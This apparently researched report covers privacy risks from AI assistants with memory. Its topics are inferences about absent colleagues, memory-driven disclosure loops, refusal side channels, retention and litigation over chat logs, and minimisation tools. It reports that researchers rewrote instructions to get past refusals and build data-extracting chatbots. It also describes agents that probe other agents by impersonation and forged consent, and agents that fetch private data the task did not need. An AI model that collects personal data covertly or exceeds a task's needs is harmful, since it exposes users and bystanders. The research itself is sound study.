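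The conclusion reveals the treatment of the 60 to people they hadn't chosen to tell. It also creates a false record about the 49 who aren't in treatment, which may affect promotions or shifts just as much as a true one. A false conclusion can also be hard to correct. If R. is away on Thursdays because of a custody dispute, R. has to learn of the mistake first, and can then correct it only by revealing the dispute.

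Most benchmarks count only correct inferences as leaks, but an earlier version of TOP-Bench also counted incorrect ones. It paired each of 210 harmful cases with a similar one in which an added detail ruled out the sensitive conclusion. For example, medication and a doctor's appointment might suggest that the user was ill, but the patient's profile in the same data belonged to the user's father. Eight models wrongly treated the innocent version as sensitive in 32.9 percent of cases on average, either by stating a false fact or by warning of a risk that did not exist. Qiao and colleagues attributed many of these errors to matching surface patterns, such as inferring a disease from the mention of medication and a doctor.

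The father in that example is only mentioned, and the error is attributing his illness to his child. The reverse error can also happen. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested two models in a virtual world where an assistant talks with several people. When the assistant had only the speaker's profile and the conversation turned to someone else, the models answered about the wrong person on 29.8 and 28.8 percent of turns, and about the right person only half as often. When the assistant also had the other person's profile, wrong-person answers fell to 6.5 and 8.6 percent.

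Most assistants have a detailed memory of the user and a few scraps about everyone else. The obvious way to make them more accurate about R. is to give them more information about R., which is what someone worried about accumulation wants to avoid. An assistant could decline to guess instead, and models can do this when the designer gives them the option. Lermen and colleagues' matching system gave no answer when its confidence was too low. Requiring 99 percent of its answers to be correct, rather than 90 percent, reduced the share of people it found only from 54.2 to 45.1 percent. But that system's confidence could be checked against known matches, while assistants have not been given the true reasons for other people's absences to check against.

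A written note makes the problem worse if it leaves out the doubt. If a model writes only that R. is having treatment, the next model to read the note will start from near certainty instead of 2 percent. A later remark that R. looked tired then seems to confirm the illness, although nothing has ruled out childcare as the explanation.

### What nobody has tested on real chat logs

None of these experiments inferred a sensitive fact about someone other than the user from a real chat log and then checked whether it was true. The two benchmarks that combine separate details are synthetic. Bagrow and colleagues used real posts, but the posts were public and the people they studied were on Twitter themselves. Zaman and Garimella had real logs and true answers to compare against, but only about the people who donated the logs.

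The likelihood ratios are missing too. Researchers could estimate some of them without chat logs by asking a large sample of employees whether they are in treatment and whether they avoid late shifts, take regular days off or turn down travel. The same survey would test the assumption that most undermined the 55 percent figure, by showing how often these facts occur together for other reasons. It would not show which facts users choose to mention to an assistant. People tend to remark on what is unusual, and if memory also encourages them to say more, the log may contain clues in different proportions from ordinary life.

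A direct test would need a user to donate a chat log and a colleague mentioned in it to answer a confidential questionnaire. A model would then guess the colleague's answers from the log, and the researchers would compare its guesses with the real answers and with guesses based only on how common each condition is. The researchers should also ask the user to guess. If the user in R.'s case already suspects that R. is in treatment, the assistant has added little to what the user knows, though it may still tell someone else.

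Such a study would have to be large. If 2 percent of people are in treatment, 500 pairs would include only about ten colleagues in treatment, and those ten would have more reason than the other 490 to refuse to take part. Researchers could start with more common facts, such as whether a colleague has children or is looking for another job. This would test whether a model can combine scattered remarks at all, but a model that is good at identifying parents might still be poor at identifying people in treatment.

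## Whether memory makes users say more, and whether refusal to probe prevents it

An assistant's replies can influence what a user chooses to write. In the interviewing experiments, people often revealed more to someone who seemed to know the facts already, but the interviewers were human. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested whether an assistant's memory has a similar effect. They gave the same users the same requests in two sets of conversations, and let the assistant consult its memory in only one set.

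### An experiment with 300 simulated users

The researchers simulated users by having a model, Claude Sonnet 5, play 300 adults whose records came from the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Each record had 24 attributes, including age, income, occupation, disability, health insurance and household facts such as the number of children. Each simulated user had 80 sessions with an assistant, and made one request per session, sending at most ten messages about it. Four models played the assistant in separate runs.

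The assistant wrote a summary after every session. With memory on, it could read all the earlier summaries during the next conversation. With memory off, it started each conversation without them, but the summaries still accumulated. After every fifth session, the model playing the assistant read all the summaries and guessed the user's 24 attributes. Because it had a complete set in both conditions, any difference in its guesses had to come from what happened in the conversations.

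The researchers use "leakage" to mean the share of correct guesses, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. The table shows leakage after all 80 sessions.

| Model playing the assistant | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

Most of the leakage occurred without memory. Some of it also came from good guessing, since several attributes have only two possible values and one is often much more common. Memory added five to eight percentage points, and this difference generally grew as the sessions went on. When two stronger models read the same summaries, they guessed more attributes correctly, and the difference memory made was slightly larger.

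Memory did not make users write more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they averaged 212 words per session with memory on and 241 with it off, because memory left them less to explain. Early in the runs, this sometimes reduced leakage. Later, users still wrote less with memory on, but what they wrote revealed more.

### How a hint becomes a recorded fact

In one of the simulations, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant records this. In a later session, the assistant gives advice that assumes the shifts, and the user confirms them and adds a new detail, which the assistant also records. The assistant then starts the next conversation with a fuller and more certain record, so it can assume more.

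The timing of users' disclosures suggests that they disclose more with memory on because of the assistant's replies. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, users stated one of their attributes outright in about 14 percent of messages, whether memory was on or off. In the opening messages of later sessions, written before the assistant replied, the figure was about 21 percent in both conditions. The conditions differed only after the assistant replied in those later sessions, when users stated an attribute in 18.5 percent of messages with memory on and 12.1 percent with it off.

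With memory on, 38 percent of the assistant's replies mentioned an attribute that came only from an earlier session. But it asked open questions in 10.7 percent of replies, compared with 14.2 percent with memory off. A designer who checked only for intrusive questions would therefore miss these mentions and conclude that memory had made the assistant more discreet.

In most of the extra disclosures, users stated an attribute they had previously only hinted at. They did this 1.5 times per 100 messages with memory on and 0.7 times with it off. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were almost the same, 0.6 with memory on and 0.5 with it off. If remarks about colleagues follow the same pattern, memory would seldom lead the user to raise a new subject about R., but it might well lead them to explain the Thursdays.

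Users also neither confirmed nor corrected 66 percent of the assistant's mentions. The summarising model was instructed to record only what the user had said, but it sometimes recorded its own guesses when users had not challenged them. When the assistant repeated something false from an earlier session, users corrected it 31 percent of the time. Of the false details they neither confirmed nor corrected, 65 percent went back into the record.

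To test whether an assistant's mentions of what it remembers lead users to say more, Kaneko and colleagues went back to session 40 and ran ten more sessions while another model edited the assistant's replies. They randomly divided each user's attributes into three groups. The editing model removed every mention of attributes in the first group. For the second, it removed explicit statements and requests for confirmation but left presuppositions in place. It did not edit mentions of the third.

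Users went on to state 58 of every 1,000 attributes for the first time in the group that the editor left alone, 50 in the group where it removed only explicit mentions, and 37 in the group where it removed all mentions. Removing all mentions therefore prevented 21 disclosures per 1,000 attributes. The effect of a single mention on the user's next message, which the researchers had also measured, would account for only about 9 of these. The rest would presumably have come from later rounds of the loop, in which one disclosure gives the assistant something else to mention.

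These results are about users and their households, not their colleagues or friends. The household attributes were facts such as how many people live in the home, and stating a spouse's age or job did not count as a disclosure. The same loop could develop around R., but it might be weaker or stronger. Users may hesitate to discuss a colleague's health, which would slow it. They also know less about R. than about themselves, so they would be worse at spotting a false note about R.

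### Eight people and the same loop

A model playing a user may be more agreeable than a person. Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran a pilot in which eight people each held 30 conversations with an assistant about matters in their own lives. Memory switched on or off every five sessions, and participants knew it would switch but not when. The researchers tracked eight attributes, such as age, income and marital status, and asked participants not to state any of them.

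By the end, the model could correctly guess between three and six of the eight attributes for every participant. It first guessed an attribute correctly 31 times in sessions with memory on and 7 times in sessions with memory off, and the count was higher with memory on for every participant. For seven of the eight participants, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they did not remember stating. Participants neither confirmed nor corrected 80 percent of the assistant's mentions, fairly close to the 89 percent for simulated users under a comparable restriction.

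All eight results are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect is. Like the participants in the Scharff experiments, these people were trying to hold something back, so the result may not apply to people who talk freely.

### Chatbots designed to collect personal data

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that were instructed to find out personal information, unlike Kaneko and colleagues' assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of four kinds of chatbot. One openly asked for personal details, another helped with the user's request before asking, a third also offered sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot.

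All three kinds of data-collecting chatbot obtained more personal details than the ordinary one. The two more direct kinds obtained the most, but the count included false details, and people were more likely to report giving these chatbots false or incomplete answers. Zhan and colleagues could confirm from recruitment records or obvious joke answers that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two more direct kinds, four to the sympathetic kind and three to the ordinary one.

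The sympathetic chatbot obtained less personal information than the direct ones but aroused much less suspicion. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and found its questions just as relevant. This fits the interviewing research, in which direct questions made people more aware of what they were giving away. The conversational setting also mattered, since more than 90 percent of people who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something personal, compared with 24 percent of those who saw a voluntary form offering a more personalised chat in return.

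Each person had only one conversation, about themselves, so the trial did not test memory or gossip about colleagues. It shows what someone could achieve by designing a chatbot to draw out personal information. The models initially refused direct instructions to ask users for such information, but the researchers got round these refusals by rewriting the instructions. A developer's safeguards against probing may therefore fail in a product that another company builds on the same model.

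### Changing the replies or changing the text

Kaneko and colleagues compared several ways of weakening the loop. They had a model anonymise either the user's messages before the assistant saw them or the summaries before storage. They also tried telling the assistant not to state or presuppose users' personal attributes, or ask users to confirm them, unless the user raised them in the current conversation. The assistant could still draw on what users had previously asked for, tried or preferred.

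The table gives averages for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Another model rated replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, which is how well a reply fits with and builds on earlier conversations.

| | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory on, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Anonymised user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
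| Instruction not to state or presuppose | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction reduced the share of replies that mentioned an attribute from 54 to 12 percent. It brought leakage down to the level without memory and preserved most of the improvement in quality. Anonymising the text reduced leakage further but lost most of the improvement in coherence. The researchers prefer the instruction, but someone who cared more about exposure than continuity could reasonably choose anonymisation based on the same results.

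The instruction also worked fairly well when stronger models did the guessing. In three of the four combinations tested, leakage returned to about the no-memory level. In the fourth, it fell from 62 to 58 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.

An instruction of this kind removes the extra disclosure that memory causes but does little about what users volunteer, which accounts for most of the 53 percent. The instruction Kaneko and colleagues tested also covered only the user's own attributes. To protect R., it would have to cover everyone the user mentions, which they did not test.

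### Four kinds of restraint

An assistant can avoid probing R.'s life in one way and still do it in another. The table separates four kinds of restraint.

| Restraint | What the assistant would avoid | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | Asking why R. is away on Thursdays | It takes a reason for granted, and the user confirms it |
| Not presupposing | Saying that it has left room for R.'s appointments | The user volunteers the reason |
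| Not inferring | Concluding that R. may be ill | Someone else reads the notes and draws the conclusion |
| Not repeating | Telling the manager about R.'s health | The manager guesses from a request for a venue with a lift |

The strongest evidence is for having the assistant avoid presuppositions. In the editing experiment, removing both presuppositions and explicit mentions prevented more than twice as many disclosures as removing explicit mentions alone. Banning questions would be less useful against this loop, because the assistant with memory was already asking fewer of them.

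The rule against inferring is the hardest to check, since a model may reach a conclusion without writing it down. It can also conflict with the rule against repeating. Huang and colleagues count a hint as a violation too, because nobody can make the recipient forget what it revealed. To avoid hints, an assistant has to recognise what its words imply, and a complete ban on inference would prevent that.

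People often hint at private facts in work conversations. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several people, includes instructions for generating notes in which fictional employees reveal private facts through schedules, workloads and deadlines, without presenting those facts as secrets. An assistant that withheld only explicit statements about health would pass on much of this information.

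An assistant's restraint also does not stop other people, or their software, from probing it. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* describes tests in which questioning over several turns exposed leaks in agents with strict privacy instructions. In the simulations in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), malicious agents progressed from direct requests to impersonation and forged consent. If R.'s colleague has an agent that arranges meetings, another company's agent could question it about R., even if the colleague's agent never asks a personal question.

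### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to turn down users who ask for someone's private or sensitive details, including details that anyone could find online. What counts as private depends partly on context, so a model should give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. OpenAI says in *Privacy designed with intelligence* that it trains its models to decline some requests of this kind.

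The rule has an exception for text that the user supplies. A model may summarise, translate or correct an email that contains sensitive details, as long as it doesn't add or infer missing ones. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so reworking it creates little extra risk. This reasoning works for a single email about R., but it is less convincing for a list of everything the user has said about R. in four months, because the user may never have put those remarks together.

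OpenAI has since revised the document, including in December 2025, when its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* announced principles for users under 18.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets rules for Claude that apply even when a business builds a product on the model. By default, Claude should never help with clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection. This rule would rule out some chatbots like those in Zhan and colleagues' trial, but it protects only users. Someone in R.'s position has to rely on the more general rule that Claude should not follow a business's instructions if doing so would cause significant harm to others.

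Anthropic also warns against too much caution, such as giving poor answers to medical and legal questions or asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. Asking fewer unnecessary questions would mean less probing, although Anthropic's stated concern is that excessive caution makes Claude annoying and less useful.

These rules deal mainly with revealing information or collecting it unlawfully, so a friendly remark about R.'s appointments would not obviously break them. There may be more specific instructions that outsiders cannot read. Willison points out that Anthropic publishes Claude's core instructions but not the blocks it adds for particular features. According to Claude, those blocks include notes on its memory system.

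Published tests of compliance are too broad to show how well models follow the privacy rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per part. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". The prompts were simple, everyday requests and did not cover agents. An assistant could do well on them and still make assumptions about a user's colleagues after months of conversation.

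### When the assistant needs to ask

Suppose a user writes that her partner has started to frighten her. Good advice depends on whether he has hurt or threatened her, whether he has a weapon, and whether he can read her messages. The answers are sensitive information about someone who is not there to give his side, and some may describe crimes. An assistant that refused to ask these questions would protect his privacy but make her less safe.

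Medical and legal advice raise the same difficulty. Someone worried about breast cancer needs to say whether their mother or sister had it, and at what age. An employee who wants to know whether a manager's behaviour amounts to harassment has to describe what the manager did. If refusal to probe means not asking for facts the task does not need, the assistant can still ask about all of this. But it has to decide what the task needs, and a cautious model could easily get that wrong.

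An assistant can decide whether to ask a question by checking if a different answer would change its advice. A rota depends on whether R. can work on the 14th, but not on whether R. is at a hospital or a custody hearing. The advice to the frightened user changes a great deal if her partner has a gun, so the assistant should ask about that openly. She can then see what it is trying to find out and decide whether to answer.

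An assistant that remembers a user's plan to leave her partner could put her in danger by mentioning it in a later conversation, even to be helpful, if the partner can see her screen. A rule against raising such facts until the user does would prevent this, but she would have to explain her situation again whenever she needed advice that took account of it.

Disabled users would be similarly disadvantaged. Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state or presuppose certain attributes, including disability, yet some of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad to have an assistant remember it. Average coherence fell only slightly, from 4.5 to 4.2, but it could have fallen much more for the users whose advice depends most on such facts.

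### Why a refusal can give the secret away

If an assistant declines to answer only when it holds sensitive information, each refusal reveals that it holds some. Suppose R.'s team shares an assistant, and the manager asks it why three people were away on Thursday. It replies that one was on holiday and another at a training course, but that it can't discuss R. The manager now knows that R.'s reason is sensitive, and may guess what it is.

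Kaneko and colleagues measured something similar when users did the refusing. In one version of the experiment, simulated users could not state their attributes but could decline to discuss them. When health insurance came up, users without it declined 21 percent of the time and users with it 7 percent, so a refusal suggested that a user was uninsured. If 10 percent of users had no insurance, a refusal would raise the probability that a given user was uninsured from 10 to 25 percent.

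The guessing model responded to refusals similarly. It correctly identified 41 percent of uninsured users when they refused and 27 percent when they did not. For insured users, its accuracy was 71 percent after a refusal and 90 percent without one. Refusing therefore tended to expose uninsured users and make insured users look uninsured. The pattern was the same for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income.

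These are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign who would refuse. The simulated users' refusals also reflected what Claude classed as sensitive. People in the pilot declined only about 4 percent of the time, and the pilot left out the most sensitive attributes.

Governments usually handle this problem by refusing to confirm or deny. In 1975 a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked the CIA for records of its attempts to suppress news stories about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any such records. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court allowed for answers of this kind but required the agency to justify its position publicly as far as it could. In *Halkin v. Helms*, the government likewise refused to say whether it had intercepted each plaintiff's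 messages. If it had said no to everyone whose messages it had not intercepted, refusing to answer the others would have revealed that it had intercepted theirs.

An assistant could apply a similar rule to a whole category of questions. If the manager asked why anyone was away, it would reply that it does not discuss reasons for absence but can say who is available. The manager would get the same reply about someone on holiday as about R., and so would learn nothing from it about R.'s reason.

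When an assistant refuses to discuss a category of information, it has to choose that category based on the question, not on the answer. If the manager asks why R. is away and the assistant replies that it does not discuss people's health, it reveals that the reason is medical. The assistant also has to give the same reply whether or not it knows why someone is away. Otherwise, a refusal would show that it knows something.

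An assistant also needs to refuse consistently, because a refusal can otherwise reveal what it is meant to protect. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant declines to answer 90 percent of the time when an employee is in medical treatment and 10 percent of the time when the employee is not. If 2 percent of staff are in treatment, one refusal raises the probability that the employee is in treatment to about 16 percent. Language models vary in how they answer the same question, so a written rule may not be enough to make refusals consistent. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested a strict rule under which a model that processes speech should refuse any question about bystanders it has overheard. Existing models gave bystanders little protection without extra training.

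Unlike a false denial, this kind of reply is compatible with honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to almost never lie, but allows it to withhold information and to decline a task without giving reasons, as long as it makes clear that it is declining. An assistant that knew about R.'s appointments could not honestly claim to have no information, but it could say that it does not discuss absences.

A rule based on categories also blocks harmless answers. The manager can no longer learn from the assistant that someone is on holiday, even if that person would be happy for everyone to know. The rule can't apply in the same way to R.'s colleague either, because the colleague has to be able to see what the assistant has stored about R. to correct or delete it.

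## Whether deletion and minimisation reduce the risk

An assistant cannot combine remarks about R. that its provider no longer holds. Suppose the colleague's four remarks arrive a month apart and the provider erases each one before the next. Anyone who opens the account then finds at most one. The strongest remark, about the alternate Thursdays, raises the chance that R. is having medical treatment from 2 percent to about 9 percent, on the same invented figures that gave 55 percent for all four together.

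A provider that keeps remarks longer holds more of them at once. The table shows the most revealing combination of remarks in each case, in their original order.

| Remarks held at once | Most revealing combination | Chance of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One | Thursdays | 9% |
| Two | Late shifts, Thursdays | 23% |
| Three | Late shifts, Thursdays, desk | 38% |
| Four | All | 55% |

A provider that keeps chats for 18 months would hold all four remarks together for more than a year. To avoid holding them together, it would have to delete each one within weeks.

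The calculation assumes that the colleague states each fact only once. But R. is away every second Thursday, so the colleague may mention the absence again for every new rota, and each mention restarts the retention period. The calculation also assumes that nobody, including the assistant, draws a conclusion from the facts before the deletion.

### Retention periods and what survives them

The table gives the periods in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's consumer policies at the end of 2025. Companies revise these policies often.

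| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Removal after the user deletes a chat | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Usually about two months, up to six for backups |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | About 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
| Chats used to improve models | No fixed limit once separated from the account | Up to five years | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |

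None of the retention periods for ordinary chats would prevent the four remarks from being stored together. Temporary chats would, or nearly so, but they generally don't use memory, and few users would think to open one to ask about a rota. All three companies also make exceptions for legal or safety reasons. Anthropic, for example, could keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them.

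A summary can preserve a conclusion after the evidence is deleted. Suppose the assistant rewrites its notes every month from the previous notes and the latest chats. After the second remark, a note might read "R. may have a regular appointment". Even if the provider then deletes both chats, the note keeps the 23 percent suspicion, and the next two remarks raise it to 55 percent, just as they would have if the chats had been kept. Jarin and colleagues' audit showed that ChatGPT's notes can outlast the chats they came from. To prevent this, a provider would have to record which chats each note came from and delete the note when it deletes the oldest of them.

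Backups are a smaller problem because an ordinary user, such as a curious colleague, cannot search them. A thief or a court might still obtain them.

Training is harder to undo, because deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Researchers have extracted passages of training text word for word from commercial models. Models mostly memorise text that recurs many times, so four passing remarks about R. are unlikely to resurface this way. The copy of the chat that the developer keeps for training is probably the greater risk to R.

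### The *New York Times* case

A court can also forbid deletion. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for building AI systems with its articles, and other news organisations have since joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was still deleting some. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

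On May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. If R.'s colleague had regretted the remarks and deleted the chats that June, OpenAI would have had to keep them.

The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside. The agreement made an exception for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For other users, a deletion request made during the four and a half months the order was in force could go unfulfilled long after the order ended.

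The parties then fought over which logs the newspapers could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the *Times* initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to 20 million, which *OpenAI slams court order* describes as a random sample of chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business customers' chats. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Judge Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce the whole sample.

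On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports his reasoning that even chats without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as saying that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Stein pointed to the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order, which restricts what the recipients may do with the material.

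The two sides disagreed about how well removing identifying details protects people. OpenAI said in a sworn statement that the process was not designed to remove private information that does not identify anyone. The blog post *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticised the court for assuming that OpenAI could simply anonymise the logs. If a user wrote that a colleague was away every second Thursday for treatment, that detail could remain after R.'s name was removed, and people in the same office would know who it was about.

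The risk of re-identification also depends on who receives the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) quotes Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer for the state, who considers re-identification a real worry in general but cannot imagine the lawyers in this case attempting it. His view is a good answer to fears about the lawyers, who want to know how people use ChatGPT to read the news, but it is less reassuring about a breach, because each new copy of the logs gives thieves another chance to steal them.

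Random sampling protects R. by making it unlikely that several of R.'s remarks are exposed together, a point neither side seems to have stressed. The sample came from tens of billions of logs, so the chance that it included any particular chat was at most about 1 in 1,000. If R.'s four remarks were in four separate chats from that period, the chance that the sample included at least two of them was at most about 6 in a million. A sample of whole accounts would have kept the remarks together. If a single chat contains a secret, sampling makes exposure less likely but doesn't disguise the secret.

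In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs. OpenAI says it has complied with the earlier order for 20 million logs.

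In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what one of their lawyers called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that its opponents were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). By early November the court had not yet ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

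The accusations show how litigation can penalise practices that protect people mentioned in chats. The newspapers allege that OpenAI deleted about a third of all conversation data in the month after they sued, and that it should have suspended routine deletion at once. They also complain about the redactions. According to filings summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI made billions of them, which hid the names of news outlets and journalists and made the logs hard to search. A provider that wants short retention therefore has to adopt it before anyone sues. Kriger made a similar point about OpenAI's privacy argument, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data.

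### Why a filter passes every tile

Minimisation can begin before any information is stored. Users can send less, providers can save less to memory or retrieve less of it for each task, and agents can collect less through their tools. The usual safeguard for what users send is a filter that removes names, addresses or diagnoses from each message before the model receives it.

Such a filter fails against a mosaic because it judges one remark at a time. A much better filter than any on sale could use the likelihood ratios for R. to block any remark that by itself would raise the chance of treatment above 10 percent. It would still let all four remarks through, because the late shifts alone raise the chance to 6 percent, the Thursdays to 9, and the desk and the trip to 4 each. Together they raise it to 55 percent. A limit low enough to stop all four, just under 4 percent, would also stop a great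 many harmless remarks about where people sit.

The filter could instead remember what it has already let through. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, a paper from April, proposes software that does this, placed between the user and an outside model. It works as follows:

1. The software looks for identifying or sensitive details in each new message, such as a name, employer, salary or medical condition.
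2. It adds any new type of detail to a register for the conversation.
3. It calculates a score for all the types found so far.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, it replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones before sending anything further to the model.
5. It puts the real details back into the model's reply before the user sees it.

The software never sends some details at all, including bank account and social security numbers.

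Each type of detail has a weight, *w*, and the score increases faster than the sum of the weights because every type makes the others count for more:

score = Σ *w* × (1 + 0.3*d*)

Here *d* is the number of other types already in the register. A name has a weight of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 alone. If the user adds a city, which has a weight of 0.5, the score rises to (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3, or 1.43. An employer has a weight of only 0.3, but adding one brings the score to 1.4 × 1.6, or 2.24, which is over the standard threshold of 2.

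Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations of seven to ten turns, about healthcare, hiring, finance and everyday matters. A filter that checked messages one at a time let through between three and six types of detail in each conversation, while CAMP reportedly let through none. But CAMP sends messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which happened at turn 5 in the everyday conversation. Later rewriting cannot withdraw those early messages from the model's provider. They would be in the provider's request logs, which Panjwani assumes an adversary can read.

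The paper reports that all the replies remained coherent and used the right names, but it gives no score for usefulness. Some replies would probably be less useful. For example, CAMP replaces a salary with a random one in a realistic range, so a model asked to work out a mortgage would use the wrong figure, and restoring the original salary in the reply would not correct the result.

CAMP would give R. almost no protection. It covers only one conversation, and the four remarks were made in four separate ones. Its register has no type for shifts, Thursdays, desks or trips, so it would at most count R.'s name each time and score 0.6. It also counts types of detail without recording whom they describe. A chat that gives one person's name, city and illness gets the same score as a chat that gives one colleague's name, another's city and a third's illness. Panjwani acknowledges that the system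 misses implied details and suggests adding a small local model to infer them.

### Separating sensitive details in memory

SP-Mem, from August 2026, works on what an assistant stores and retrieves across conversations. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, describe a memory in two parts, an ordinary one that the assistant can search and a protected one for exact private values. Suppose a user mentions their email address while asking for help with a bill:

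1. The software extracts facts from the message, both as short sentences and as links between things, such as a user and an address.
2. It checks the facts against 37 types of private information, including diagnoses, income and home addresses.
3. It replaces each private value with a vaguer one. Depending on the type, it may use an alias, mask part of the value, give a range instead of a number or have a model write a more general description.
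4. It puts the vaguer version in searchable memory and the exact value in the protected store, with a key connecting the two.
5. When the user later asks for something, it works out whether the task needs an exact value. If so, it asks the user's permission and retrieves only that value. Otherwise it uses the searchable memory.

The researchers tested this with 100 invented users, who had 21 past conversations each and made 5,400 requests in all. The software found 99.2 percent of the private values. When a request needed only the user's preferences, an assistant given the whole chat history revealed an exact private value in 16 percent of replies, while SP-Mem did so in 0.33 percent. When the user refused permission, SP-Mem still revealed an exact private value about 1.2 percent of the time.

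In the table, usefulness is how often another model rated SP-Mem's reply at least as good at completing the task as the reply from an assistant with the full history.

| Model writing the replies | Private details allowed or not needed | Private details refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B | 45% | 87% |

Ties count in SP-Mem's favour, so in the first column the full history won outright between 29 and 55 percent of the time. SP-Mem did much better against three other memory systems, so much of its loss to the full history may come from using notes instead. Some of the loss may also come from SP-Mem failing to ask for permission, which happened in 8 to 16 percent of the cases where a task needed private information. It never asked without reason. SP-Mem used 26 to 31 percent as much text as the full history,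 slightly more than the other memory systems used.

The researchers counted only exact private values. They acknowledge that vaguer versions may still help someone identify a person, and they did not test inference attacks. Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this gap is serious, because removing the name of a condition from memory barely affected how often a reader guessed it.

A further weakness for R. is that none of the 37 types covers a pattern of absences, so SP-Mem would store the four remarks in searchable memory as ordinary facts. Part of that memory consists of links between things, so a search for R. might well return all four together. If the colleague had stated R.'s diagnosis outright, SP-Mem would probably have protected it better, but it would have requested permission to use it from the colleague, not R. The protected store also gathers the most sensitive details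 in one place, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

### Agents that collect more than the task needs

An agent can defeat minimisation by fetching information that nobody typed. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 office tasks with invented records. The information strictly necessary for each task was defined beforehand, and the tools could supply it without anything else. In one task, an agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which included a home address and a national identity number.

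The share of tasks in which the agent fetched private information it did not need ranged from 6.8 percent for a small Llama model to 52.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The Llama model completed only 54 percent of its tasks, which partly explains its low figure. Models that completed more tasks generally also collected more. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7 percent compared with 86.5 percent) and fetched unneeded private information in only 20.6 percent, which suggests that a capable agent does not have to collect so much.

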